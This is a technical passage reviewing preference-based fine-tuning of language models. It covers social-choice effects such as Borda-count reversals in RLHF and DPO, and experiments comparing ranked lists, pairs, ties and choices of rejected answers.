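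It is debatable whether partial help is the wrong winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and partial help is the only answer here that nobody ranks last. Critics reply that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns to omit a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other content. They prove that no method can always work out how options rank by average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone.

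A result that depends on which losing answers the builder happened to include is harder to defend. This way of counting votes also rewards dishonesty. If the three raters who prefer the full answer falsely ranked the refusal above partial help, the full answer would win with 6 votes to the refusal's 5 and partial help's 4.

### The two- and three-option simulation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the reversal on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model that had not been instruction-tuned. The prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and listed the options. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew two colours at random and a voter from the simulated population, then recorded which colour the voter preferred. They then trained the policy on these pairs with RLHF.

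Three voters preferred blue to red and two preferred red to blue. The trained policy gave red almost no probability when these were the only colours, but almost all of the probability when green was added in the same position as the refusal in the table above.

The near-certainty arises partly because the set-up had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that without such a penalty, the best policy always picks the answer with the highest Borda count, however narrow its lead. A penalty would have made the choice less certain, but the fitted scores would still have put red above blue.

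### How often each answer appears

An added answer has more influence when it appears more often in the data. If the builder doesn't draw answers uniformly, each answer's Borda count becomes its chance of beating an answer drawn from the builder's distribution.

Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large groups of raters and three answers. One group values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The first two answers appear equally often. DPO scores the second answer above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but below the first when the third makes up 4%. Collecting more data with the same mix would not undo the reversal.

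The first two answers are nearly tied, though, with raters choosing the second in 50.2% of direct comparisons, so a small effect from the extra option is enough to reverse their order. A larger lead is harder to reverse. In the five-rater example, where the full answer leads partial help by 60% to 40%, partial help overtakes it once refusals exceed a fifth of the sampled answers. The full answer stays ahead with four full answers, four partial ones and one refusal, but adding two slightly reworded refusals puts partial help ahead.

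Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in real opinions, using surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Of the sample, 45% leaned Republican, 48% leaned Democratic, and 7% leaned neither way or declined to say. The researchers estimated how much each group valued each option and calculated the Borda counts. When the options were sampled equally, the third option came first, although every group ranked it second or third. Averaging the groups' estimated values, weighted by group size, put "not at all likely" first. Moving a fifth of the sampling weight between options also changed the Borda winner.

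Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the mix could alter the Borda order for 306 (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). Realistic levels of political disagreement can therefore produce the effect. The figures are weaker evidence about preference datasets, because respondents chose one option to describe themselves and the researchers inferred the pairwise preferences from a model.

### Remedies and their costs

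One proposal replaces the Borda count with a *maximal lottery*, which gives each option a probability of being chosen. The probabilities are set so that no other lottery beats this one on average, when each contest between two options counts by the size of its majority. An option that beats every other by majority vote gets probability 1, so in the five-rater example the full answer wins with or without the refusal. If the majorities form a cycle in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red by equal margins, each option gets probability 1/3.

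Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a second policy towards this goal. At each step, the policy writes several answers and earns a reward for each based on its win rate against the others. Unpopular answers become rare in the policy's own samples, so they stop influencing which of the popular answers wins. This policy gave blue nearly all the probability with both two and three colours. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third, whereas standard RLHF settled on a single colour. However, the test was easy for the second policy because its win rates came from a table of the three colours. For free text, developers would need a model that predicts the winner of any pair, or a supply of new judgements during training.

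*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) warns that maximal lotteries also shift abruptly when the mix of raters changes. If the group that prefers full answers shrank from 51% to 49% of the raters in the example, the lottery would switch from always answering fully to always helping in part. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that switching from RLHF to this kind of training brings no benefit when preferences do fit the Bradley-Terry model, because both then favour the same answer.

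A cheaper option is to collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many majority contests an answer wins. In the example, the full answer wins two contests, partial help wins one, and the refusal wins none. The builder still has to pay for the extra votes, and the training data no longer records how divided the raters were.

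Other corrections change the weights of the answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-duplicates then split one weight between them. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training on the original data gave descriptions of romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions of art scored highest. With the weights, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the scores. The method requires a measure of distance between texts and a definition of the space of possible answers. Its guarantee also assumes many comparisons of every pair.

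Shirali and colleagues aim instead for the average of what different groups of raters want, which requires information about the raters. An approximate correction to DPO requires knowing which labels came from the same person. An exact correction requires a label from every group on every pair, and it learns only from pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that with more than three groups, no exact DPO-style loss can use the other pairs. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores can use those pairs, but the developer has to train and store all the models.

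They tested the exact correction by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The correction raised the share of test pairs on which DPO agreed with the groups' average preference from 67.4% to 71.7%. To label each pair, they sampled the groups' votes repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be expensive with human raters.

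### From a few options to free text

In a vote between three colours, the options are fixed and every pair is compared hundreds of times. But a language model can write practically unlimited answers to a prompt, and most answers in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison, which is too few for a reliable win rate. The network therefore has to infer scores from features that answers share, such as length, tone or whether they refuse. The Borda theorem lets every answer have its own score, so it can't be used to predict how the network will group answers. For example, adding refusals might shift the scores of all cautious answers, or only of those that begin with an apology.

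With so many possible answers, there is also unlikely to be one that beats every other by majority vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose looking instead for the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. This group always exists, but it could be very large, and they don't test in their simulation whether training on free text would find it.

The experiments with the Oppenheimer question and the descriptions of Paris are closer to practice because their reward models take real sentences as input. But each experiment used only one prompt, and the researchers designed the raters' disagreements. Procaccia and colleagues caution that their case study doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems in real datasets, and they expect ordinary descriptions of Paris to fall less neatly into categories.

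## Experiments comparing ranked lists with pairs

In theory, if raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, ranked lists should have only a small advantage over the pairs they imply. Researchers have compared language models trained on lists with models trained on pairs, but many of these comparisons change several things at once, including the number of answers the model trains on, the loss and the amount of compute.

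### LiPO and the weighting of pairs

*LiPO*, a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues at Google, reported an early comparison using models that are small by current standards. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, which was either a Reddit post to summarize or a conversation with an AI assistant. A larger model, trained on human preferences, then compared the eight answers. Each answer's label was its average probability of winning, which is its Borda count within the list.

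The researchers then trained the small model on these lists with several losses. One was the DPO loss on every pair in the list, and another was the Plackett-Luce loss on the whole ranking. A third, LiPO-λ, uses the DPO loss on every pair but multiplies it by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here ψ is an answer's label, and τ is its position in the list when sorted by the policy's implicit scores. The first factor grows with the gap in quality between the two answers. The second is largest when one of them is at the top. The weight, which comes from research on search engines, equals how much a standard measure of ranking quality would change if the two answers swapped places.

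One of the earlier lists had labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and the other had labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If the policy already ranks both lists correctly, the pair of best and worst answers gets about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second. Within the first list, the pair of best and middle answers gets four times the weight of the pair of middle and worst answers. The weights therefore account for the sizes of the gaps between labels, which a bare ranking leaves out, and reduce the influence of the lower part of the list.

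A Google model, PaLM 2, judged each trained model's answers against reference texts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Loss, on the same lists of eight | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett-Luce on the whole ranking | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

The margins of error are about one point. Fitting the whole ranking was no better than fitting all its pairs, but weighting the pairs added one to three points. Human raters who saw outputs from all three models chose LiPO-λ's summary 40% of the time, the all-pairs model's 19% and the Plackett-Luce model's 16%. For conversations, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

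Liu and colleagues also trained on 2,600 lists of three answers that people had ranked. The lists had no scores, so the researchers gave the three ranks evenly spaced labels. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, all-pairs DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. The test used only 155 prompts, so the difference between LiPO-λ and all-pairs DPO is two or three prompts.

### Two ways to model a ranked choice

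Tang and Feng compared lists and pairs on a newer model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The pairwise data kept the best and worst answers. The list data kept all five and marked either the best answer or the top two in order.

Their first loss applies the *multinomial logit* model, as economists call the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, to DPO's implicit scores. In the earlier example of answers A, B and C with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponential of A's score is 0.665 of the total for all three. If A is the best answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of that share, or 0.41. A training step pushes A's score up with a strength of 0.335, which is 1 minus A's share. It pushes B down with a strength of 0.245 and C with a strength of 0.090, which are their own shares, so a higher-scoring rival is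 pushed down harder. For a top-two record, a second term of the same form compares the second answer with those below it.

The other loss uses a *Mallows* model, which starts from an order instead of scores. It assumes that each prompt has one central ranking of the answers and that raters' rankings scatter around it. A ranking at distance d from the central one has a probability proportional to φ^d, where φ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when raters vary more. Most measures of distance make it hard to calculate how often raters pick a given answer. Tang and Feng use one called the Reverse Major Index (RMJ), for which the probability of picking answer y from a list S of n answers is simply

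$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{d}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{n-1}}$$

In this formula, d is the number of answers in the list that the central ranking places above y. If φ is 0.5, raters pick the five answers in a list, from highest-ranked to lowest, with probabilities of 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%. From a list of two, they pick the better answer two-thirds of the time, no matter how much better it is, because the formula uses only an answer's position.

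Three steps turn this into a loss:

1. Take the negative logarithm of the probability. The denominator doesn't depend on the policy, which leaves −log φ times d. Training therefore lowers the number of answers that the policy scores above the chosen one.
2. Estimate φ for each prompt from the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. Prompts on which preferences vary less get more weight.
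3. Smooth the count. A count changes in jumps, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so a logistic curve replaces each jump.

The result is

$$L = -\log\phi(x)\sum_{i\neq w}\sigma(s_i - s_w)$$

Here s is DPO's implicit score and w is the chosen answer. After smoothing, the gaps between the policy's own scores matter again, but differently from DPO. If the policy scores the rejected answer four points above the chosen one, DPO's push rises from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.98. The Mallows push is greatest when the two scores are equal and falls to 7% of that strength at the same four-point error. A label that strongly contradicts the policy therefore has little effect, whether the label is right or wrong. Tang and Feng suggest that robustness to noisy labels may explain why this loss did well.

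### Win rates, length and the choice of judge

Tang and Feng's main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also gives a *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of the win rate corrected for differences in length. Their second test, Arena-Hard, has 500 technical prompts. They scored it with two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini.

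| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| Best against worst, DPO | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Best against worst, Mallows | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Best of five, multinomial logit | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Best of five, Mallows | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
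| Top two of five, multinomial logit | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Top two of five, Mallows | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

DPO is the two-answer case of the multinomial logit loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of the list. Replacing the pair with a choice of the best answer from five raised the raw win rate by 7.8 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 0.1, so the raw gain probably came largely from longer answers. Adding the second answer's rank lowered both rates slightly.

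The Mallows loss raised the raw win rate by 8.5 points over DPO on the same pairs. Replacing the pairs with top-two rankings added another 4.3 points. About two-thirds of the raw gain over DPO therefore came from the change of loss, which required no lists. After the length correction, the best list result was only 0.7 points above DPO. SimPO, a pairwise method that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, had the highest length-controlled win rate, at 44.2%.

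The results also depended on the judge. On Arena-Hard, the best list model scored 4.6 points higher than DPO with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, but 0.1 points lower with GPT-5-mini. The best result under GPT-5-mini came from the Mallows loss on ordinary pairs.

Results on two other models were mixed. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the Mallows loss on top-two rankings raised the raw rate from DPO's 56.1% to 59.8% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 58.0% to 55.6%. On Mistral-7B, it raised the raw rate from 19.9% to 37.6% and the length-controlled rate from 23.3% to 29.6%, but its Arena-Hard score was almost identical to DPO's.

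### Training on every implied pair

Tang and Feng also tried DPO on all the pairs that a top-two ranking implies. With five answers, the best is paired with each of the other four and the second-best with the remaining three, which makes seven pairs. Training on all of these pairs gave the worst result of any treatment of the rankings. The length-controlled win rate fell from 41.2% to 33.0% and the raw rate from 40.2% to 38.5%. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers fell from 62.4% to 52.0%.

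*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) found the opposite on Mistral-7B. Each list held eight answers from a mixture of models, and a reward model labelled the answers. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with its starting point on the AlpacaEval prompts. DPO on the best and worst answers won 74.8% of comparisons, DPO on all 28 pairs won 82.8%, and DPO on the best answer against each of the other seven won 86.7%. On a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B, the win rates were 58.0%, 57.2% and 58.7%, in the same order, so the extra pairs made little difference.

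The results probably conflict partly because the researchers combined the pairs differently. Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss over all pairs from a prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues had done for InstructGPT. Tang and Feng's conversion multiplied the training data, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5, which suggests about seven times as many updates on the same prompts. More updates give the policy more chances to overfit the labels or drift from the reference model. Zhao and colleagues also chose the best value of β for each method.

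The two studies also used different kinds of rejected answers. In a list drawn from many models, the worst answer may be so poor that comparing a better one with it provides little information. Zhao and colleagues argue that a larger pool of rejected answers reduces the influence of these easy comparisons. The five answers in Tang and Feng's lists all came from one model, so the worst was probably closer in quality to the preferred one. Neither study tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

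In experiments on Mistral-7B, the order of the seven lower answers added little. Comparing the best answer with each of the others ignores that order. The model trained this way did better on AlpacaEval than the one trained on all pairs, and scored about one point lower according to two reward models.

### Unreliable order in the middle of a list

The middle of a ranking is the hardest part to get right because the answers there tend to be close in quality. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's error on each answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a list of five, the best and second answers are typically 0.67 apart, and the judge would reverse two answers at that gap 17% of the time. The second and third are typically 0.50 apart, which raises the rate to 24%. The best and worst are typically 2.33 apart, and at that gap the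 judge would reverse them in about one list in 2,000. In a list of eight, the two middle answers are typically only 0.31 apart, and the judge would reverse them a third of the time.

DPO starts training with the same gradient weight of 0.5 on every pair, so a pair of nearly equal responses initially has as much influence as a pair with a clear winner. If the labeling errors are random, they partly cancel across prompts, but they still add noise to each update.

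Adjacent responses in a ranked list often have similar scores. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, had five model configurations of different strengths answer each prompt and scored the answers with a reward model. The median gap between the best and worst answers was 17.9 points. Even so, 41% of the lists had at least one pair of adjacent answers that tied or were less than half a point apart. The researchers removed these lists before training, leaving 2,279 of 3,854.

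Tang and Feng examined the drawbacks of ranking further down the list by varying how many of the five answers they ranked, using the Mallows loss throughout.

| Answers ranked, out of five | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| Top three | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 |
| Top four, which fixes the whole order | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

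They suggest that lower ranks add noise because they are harder to distinguish. Their loss makes this more important, because ranking further down replaces some easy comparisons with close ones. For a top-two ranking, the loss puts a weight of 4 on the comparison between the best answer and the second, and a weight of 1 on the comparison between the second and each of the three unranked answers. For a whole ranking, it compares only neighbours, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

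The evidence for stopping at two is modest. The standard error on the raw win rates is 1.7 points, so those differences could be due to chance, and the top three did best on Arena-Hard. The length-controlled rates have much smaller standard errors, but these errors don't include variation between training runs.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that a strict order can do harm. Their loss trains the policy to maximize a smoothed version of a ranking-quality measure closely related to the one behind LiPO's weights. Performance tended to fall as the smoothed version came closer to the exact measure. They think that imposing a strict order on several good answers with similar labels can make the policy less likely to produce some of them.

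### GraphDPO and equal ranks

If the judge has no reason to prefer one answer over another, the builder can leave the two unordered. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, do this with a method called GraphDPO. It represents the preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each answer to every answer that is strictly worse. Tied answers have no arrow between them. Each answer i then has the loss

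$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\,\text{worse than}\,i} e^{s_j}}$$

and training averages this over all answers that have at least one worse answer below them.

In one example, eight computer programs pass 100%, 100%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 0%, 0% and 0% of their tests. The graph has 21 arrows, one for each pair of programs with different scores. A strict ranking orders all 28 pairs, so it would add seven comparisons between programs with equal scores. The problem is worse when answers are only right or wrong. With three right answers and five wrong ones, a strict ranking would order 13 of the 28 pairs arbitrarily.

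The Amazon researchers trained two models with 4 billion parameters on answers sampled from the current policy, then tested them on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). They scored the results using exact answers or software tests, without an AI judge. All the methods started with eight answers per prompt, but DPO used only the best and worst.

| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
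|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| Plackett-Luce, strict order | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

Replacing one pair with a strict list changed the scores by 1.8, −0.4 and 0.5 points, and replacing the strict list with GraphDPO raised them by a further 3.6, 5.1 and 4.1 points. A version of GraphDPO that also ranks a verified solution above the sampled answers scored up to 1.5 points higher, but the other methods in the table weren't given a verified solution.

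A smaller experiment on GSM8K separates the effect of ties from that of list length. With two answers per prompt, the strict-list loss and GraphDPO are both identical to DPO when one answer is right and the other wrong. They differ only when both answers are right or both are wrong, because the strict list then imposes an arbitrary order. In single training runs, the strict list scored 86.7% and GraphDPO 88.8%, a gap of 2.1 points. With eight answers the gap was 3.7 points, so more than half of GraphDPO's advantage was present when the losses differed only in how they treated ties.

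These results support leaving ties unordered more than they support detailed rankings. Every answer on the two mathematics tests is either right or wrong, so there are no intermediate responses to rank. On APPS, the untrained model's eight programs had three or more score levels for only 18% of prompts. Liu, Sun and colleagues report that GraphDPO's improvement over the untrained model grew with the number of levels, from 16.8 points with two to 36.2 points with four or more. But the group with four or more levels had only 13 prompts. The "two-level" group had 329 of the 400 prompts, even though fewer than half of the prompts had two or more levels, so it must include many prompts on which all eight programs scored the same.

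### Lists and pairs with equal training steps

Haldar and colleagues compared all-pairs DPO with the Plackett-Luce loss on the same filtered lists of five, using the same number of training steps. Each list implies ten pairs, so they made the pairwise batches ten times larger to keep the number of comparisons per step equal.

They used the Spearman correlation to measure how well the trained model's probabilities reproduced the reward model's ranking of answers to new prompts. This correlation is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

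| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on all pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce on the whole ranking | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| Ranked f-divergence, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |

Fitting the whole list at once added between 0.005 and 0.014. The gain was consistent across the models but small, even though the researchers had removed the unclear rankings.

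The last row is their own method, *ranked f-divergence optimization*. An f-divergence, such as total variation, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The method forms one distribution of preferred answers and another of less preferred ones, then trains the policy to separate them. In a list of five, it draws the preferred answer from ranks 1 to 4 with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. It then draws an answer ranked below that one, giving more weight to those further down.

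In the total-variation version, each answer's net weight is the probability of drawing it as preferred minus the probability of drawing it as less preferred. From the top-ranked answer to the bottom, the net weights are 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54. Training barely pushes the middle answer up or down, so an error in its position does little harm.

This change of loss added between 0.03 and 0.08 to the correlation, several times as much as the change from pairs to lists. A higher correlation doesn't guarantee better writing, or even a better choice of the top answer. On the 7B model, the Plackett-Luce version gave the best answer the highest probability for 30.5% of prompts, compared with 28.4% for the total-variation version.

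Haldar and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare the trained models' answers with those of the untrained models. The total-variation version of Qwen2.5-1.5B won 81.2% of its comparisons, and the Plackett-Luce version won 56.5%. These are raw win rates, and the test didn't include a model trained on pairs.

### Separating the list from the loss and the budget

Four of the studies fitted models to the same rankings twice, once as pairs and once as full lists. The next table includes only losses from the Plackett-Luce family, so that the loss differs as little as possible between pairs and lists.

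| Study and measure | Split into pairs | Fitted as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, summaries, win rate | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, conversations, win rate | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2-0.5B, win rate | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Mistral-7B, win rate | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Haldar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, correlation | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| Tang and Feng, top two only, length-controlled win rate | 33.0 | 40.1 |

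Except in Tang and Feng's experiment, the two treatments give nearly equal results. This agrees with Han and Xu's simulation, in which splitting complete rankings into pairs increased the error only slightly. Tang and Feng's all-pairs model trained more than three times as long as their list models, so its poor result may be due more to the extra training than to the split.

Whether a list is better than a single pair of the best and worst answers depends on the measure. In Tang and Feng's experiments, the gain from the best of five was 7.8 points in raw win rate, but 0.1 after the length correction and −0.8 on Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as judge. Zhao and colleagues found that the Plackett-Luce loss raised the raw win rate by 8.7 points on Mistral-7B and lowered it by 0.9 on Qwen2-0.5B. Liu, Sun and colleagues used exact answers and software tests instead of a judge, and found changes between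 −0.4 and 1.8 points. The large gains from lists alone therefore come from raw win rates, which longer answers can inflate.

These comparisons with a single pair also favour lists because the list methods train on more data. The builder scores five or eight answers, but the pairwise method trains on only two of them. Tang and Feng's list models trained for 3.5 hours, and their DPO model trained for 1.5 hours. An equal comparison would give the pairwise method more prompts or more training.

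One of Tang and Feng's results comes close to such a comparison. Their best list method matched DPO's full-data performance after using about 40% of the data. By then it had used about as many answers as DPO, since five answers for 40% of the prompts is the same number as two for every prompt. It had also trained for about as long (40% of 3.5 hours, or 1.4 hours). The list method therefore did about as well as DPO when answers and training time were roughly equal, even though it also used the loss that had done better on raw win rates.

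Scoring the extra answers takes little work when a reward model or a set of software tests does it, as in nearly all of these experiments. Human raters would have to read and rank each additional answer. Of the five studies, only LiPO included lists that people had ranked, in the experiment with lists of three answers and 155 test prompts.

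## Experiments on which answer to mark as rejected

Anyone building a dataset of pairs instead of ranked lists still has to choose which of the weaker answers to mark as rejected. The results of two 2025 studies appear to conflict on how much this choice matters. In one, changing the rejected answer changed a model's win rate by as much as 20 points, while in the other it made a difference of about three points.

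### Two hundred answers to each prompt

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, paired the best and worst of a model's own answers, as scored by a reward model, and tested whether drawing more answers would improve the pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with five answers per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

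To find out why, they sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For every prompt, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the reward scores and picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers give 21 pairings, so the four models required 84 training runs.

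In most cases, the best results came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best and worst of five answers. When the rejected answer was only one standard deviation below the chosen one, the win rate was 34.6%, still higher than the model's 23.8% before training on the pairs.

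The three-point gain is somewhat uncertain, because two groups' results with much the same recipe differ by as much. The SimPO paper had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model, using the best and worst of five answers. A comparison within the experiment is more convincing. With the best of 200 as the chosen answer, rejecting the answer two standard deviations below the mean gave 48.1%, and rejecting the worst gave 43.1%.

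Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 answers per prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
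| One above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two above | 28.4 | not applicable |

In the first column, the win rate hardly changes when the rejected answer scores between the mean and two standard deviations below it, but drops sharply outside that range. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about five answers in 200 fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. Replacing the worst answer with roughly the fifth-worst therefore raised the win rate by five points, which suggests a problem specific to the last few answers. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) describes such answers as degenerate and warns that they can form overly easy pairs.

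The DPO loss contains the policy's implicit scores, not the reward model's, so, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains, a pair loses weight only as the policy's own margin on it grows. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss flattening when the reward gap is very large, but it is more likely that the policy quickly learns to tell a good answer from a garbled one and then has little left to learn from the pair. The training records fit this explanation. Of six datasets with the same chosen answers, the one with the worst rejected answers reached the lowest training loss but did not produce the best model.

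### Where the worst of five falls

Xiao and colleagues recommend marking the best of all the sampled answers as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. They call the worst of five an effective proxy for the answer two standard deviations below the mean.

For a normal distribution, the lowest of five draws is an inaccurate proxy for a point two standard deviations below the mean. It lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls beyond two only 11% of the time. It would take about 27 draws for the lowest to average two standard deviations below. The paper's appendix approximates this distance for large samples as √(2 log n) standard deviations, which gives 1.79 for five draws and so makes the proxy look more accurate than it is.

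The recipe can still work, because 1.16 standard deviations below the mean is well within the range where the results in the table barely change. The researchers kept the worst of five answers as the rejected one and raised the number of candidates for the chosen answer from five to 200. Win rates rose for all four models, except for a slight dip for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200 candidates.

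### Varying one side of the pair at a time

To test their theory that rejected answers often matter little, Pan and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an Allen Institute for AI model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They collected five answers per prompt from several models and used a reward model to label them best, high, medium, low and worst. In one series of datasets they kept the best answer as chosen and varied the rejected one, and in the other they kept the worst answer as rejected and varied the chosen one. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a smaller collection of conversations. The length-controlled win rates are averages of three runs.

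| Chosen over rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected answer moved the win rate by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7. But a better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers when the rejected one stays the same, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the effect of the chosen answer's quality from the effect of the gap.

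In one comparison, both the chosen and rejected answers improved by about two points on the reward model's scale, so the gap between them stayed at about 3.5. The win rate rose from 24.3% to 33.0%. In another, the chosen answers improved by three points while the gap stayed at about 1.4, and the win rate rose from 21.3% to 28.4%. The researchers then kept the chosen answers fixed and swapped in worse rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 percentage points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8. Improving both answers by one point therefore raised the win rate by between 2.3 and 4.0 percentage points, while widening the gap by one point with worse rejected answers raised it by less than one.

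Pan and colleagues also report larger gains, of 3.0 and 4.6 percentage points, from widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers in comparisons meant to hold the quality of the chosen answers constant. But the chosen answers in those comparisons differ by 1.4 and 0.6 reward points, so the comparisons with identical chosen answers are better evidence of the gap's effect.

The starting model scored 12.7%. Fine-tuning it on the best UltraFeedback answers, with no rejected answers, raised this to 35.8%. DPO with the best and worst answers reached 36.5%, and DPO with fresh rejected answers from the current policy reached 37.6%. Imitating the chosen answers was therefore enough for nearly all of the improvement, and the rejected answers added little.

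### Other models' answers and the model's own

The two sets of results are more consistent than they first appear. Pan and colleagues' argument predicts the flat range that Xiao and colleagues found between the mean and two standard deviations below it. Pan and colleagues did not test the harm from rejecting the worst of hundreds of answers, because their worst answer was the lowest of only five. Among those five, the worst answer was the best one to reject.

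The studies differ on how much close pairs lower performance. Xiao and colleagues' main experiment compared two datasets with the same chosen answers, which were two standard deviations above the mean. The win rate was 13.6 points lower when the rejected answers were one standard deviation above the mean than when they were two below it. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, rejecting the second-best answer instead of the worst lowered the result by only 2.9 points.

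The source of the answers probably explains much of this. Pan and colleagues' chosen answers came from other models, some of them better than the one being trained, so it could learn a lot from imitation alone. Xiao and colleagues' answers all came from the model being trained, so it learns less by imitating them and has to learn more from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. This agrees with Won and colleagues' analysis of chosen answers drawn from the reference model.

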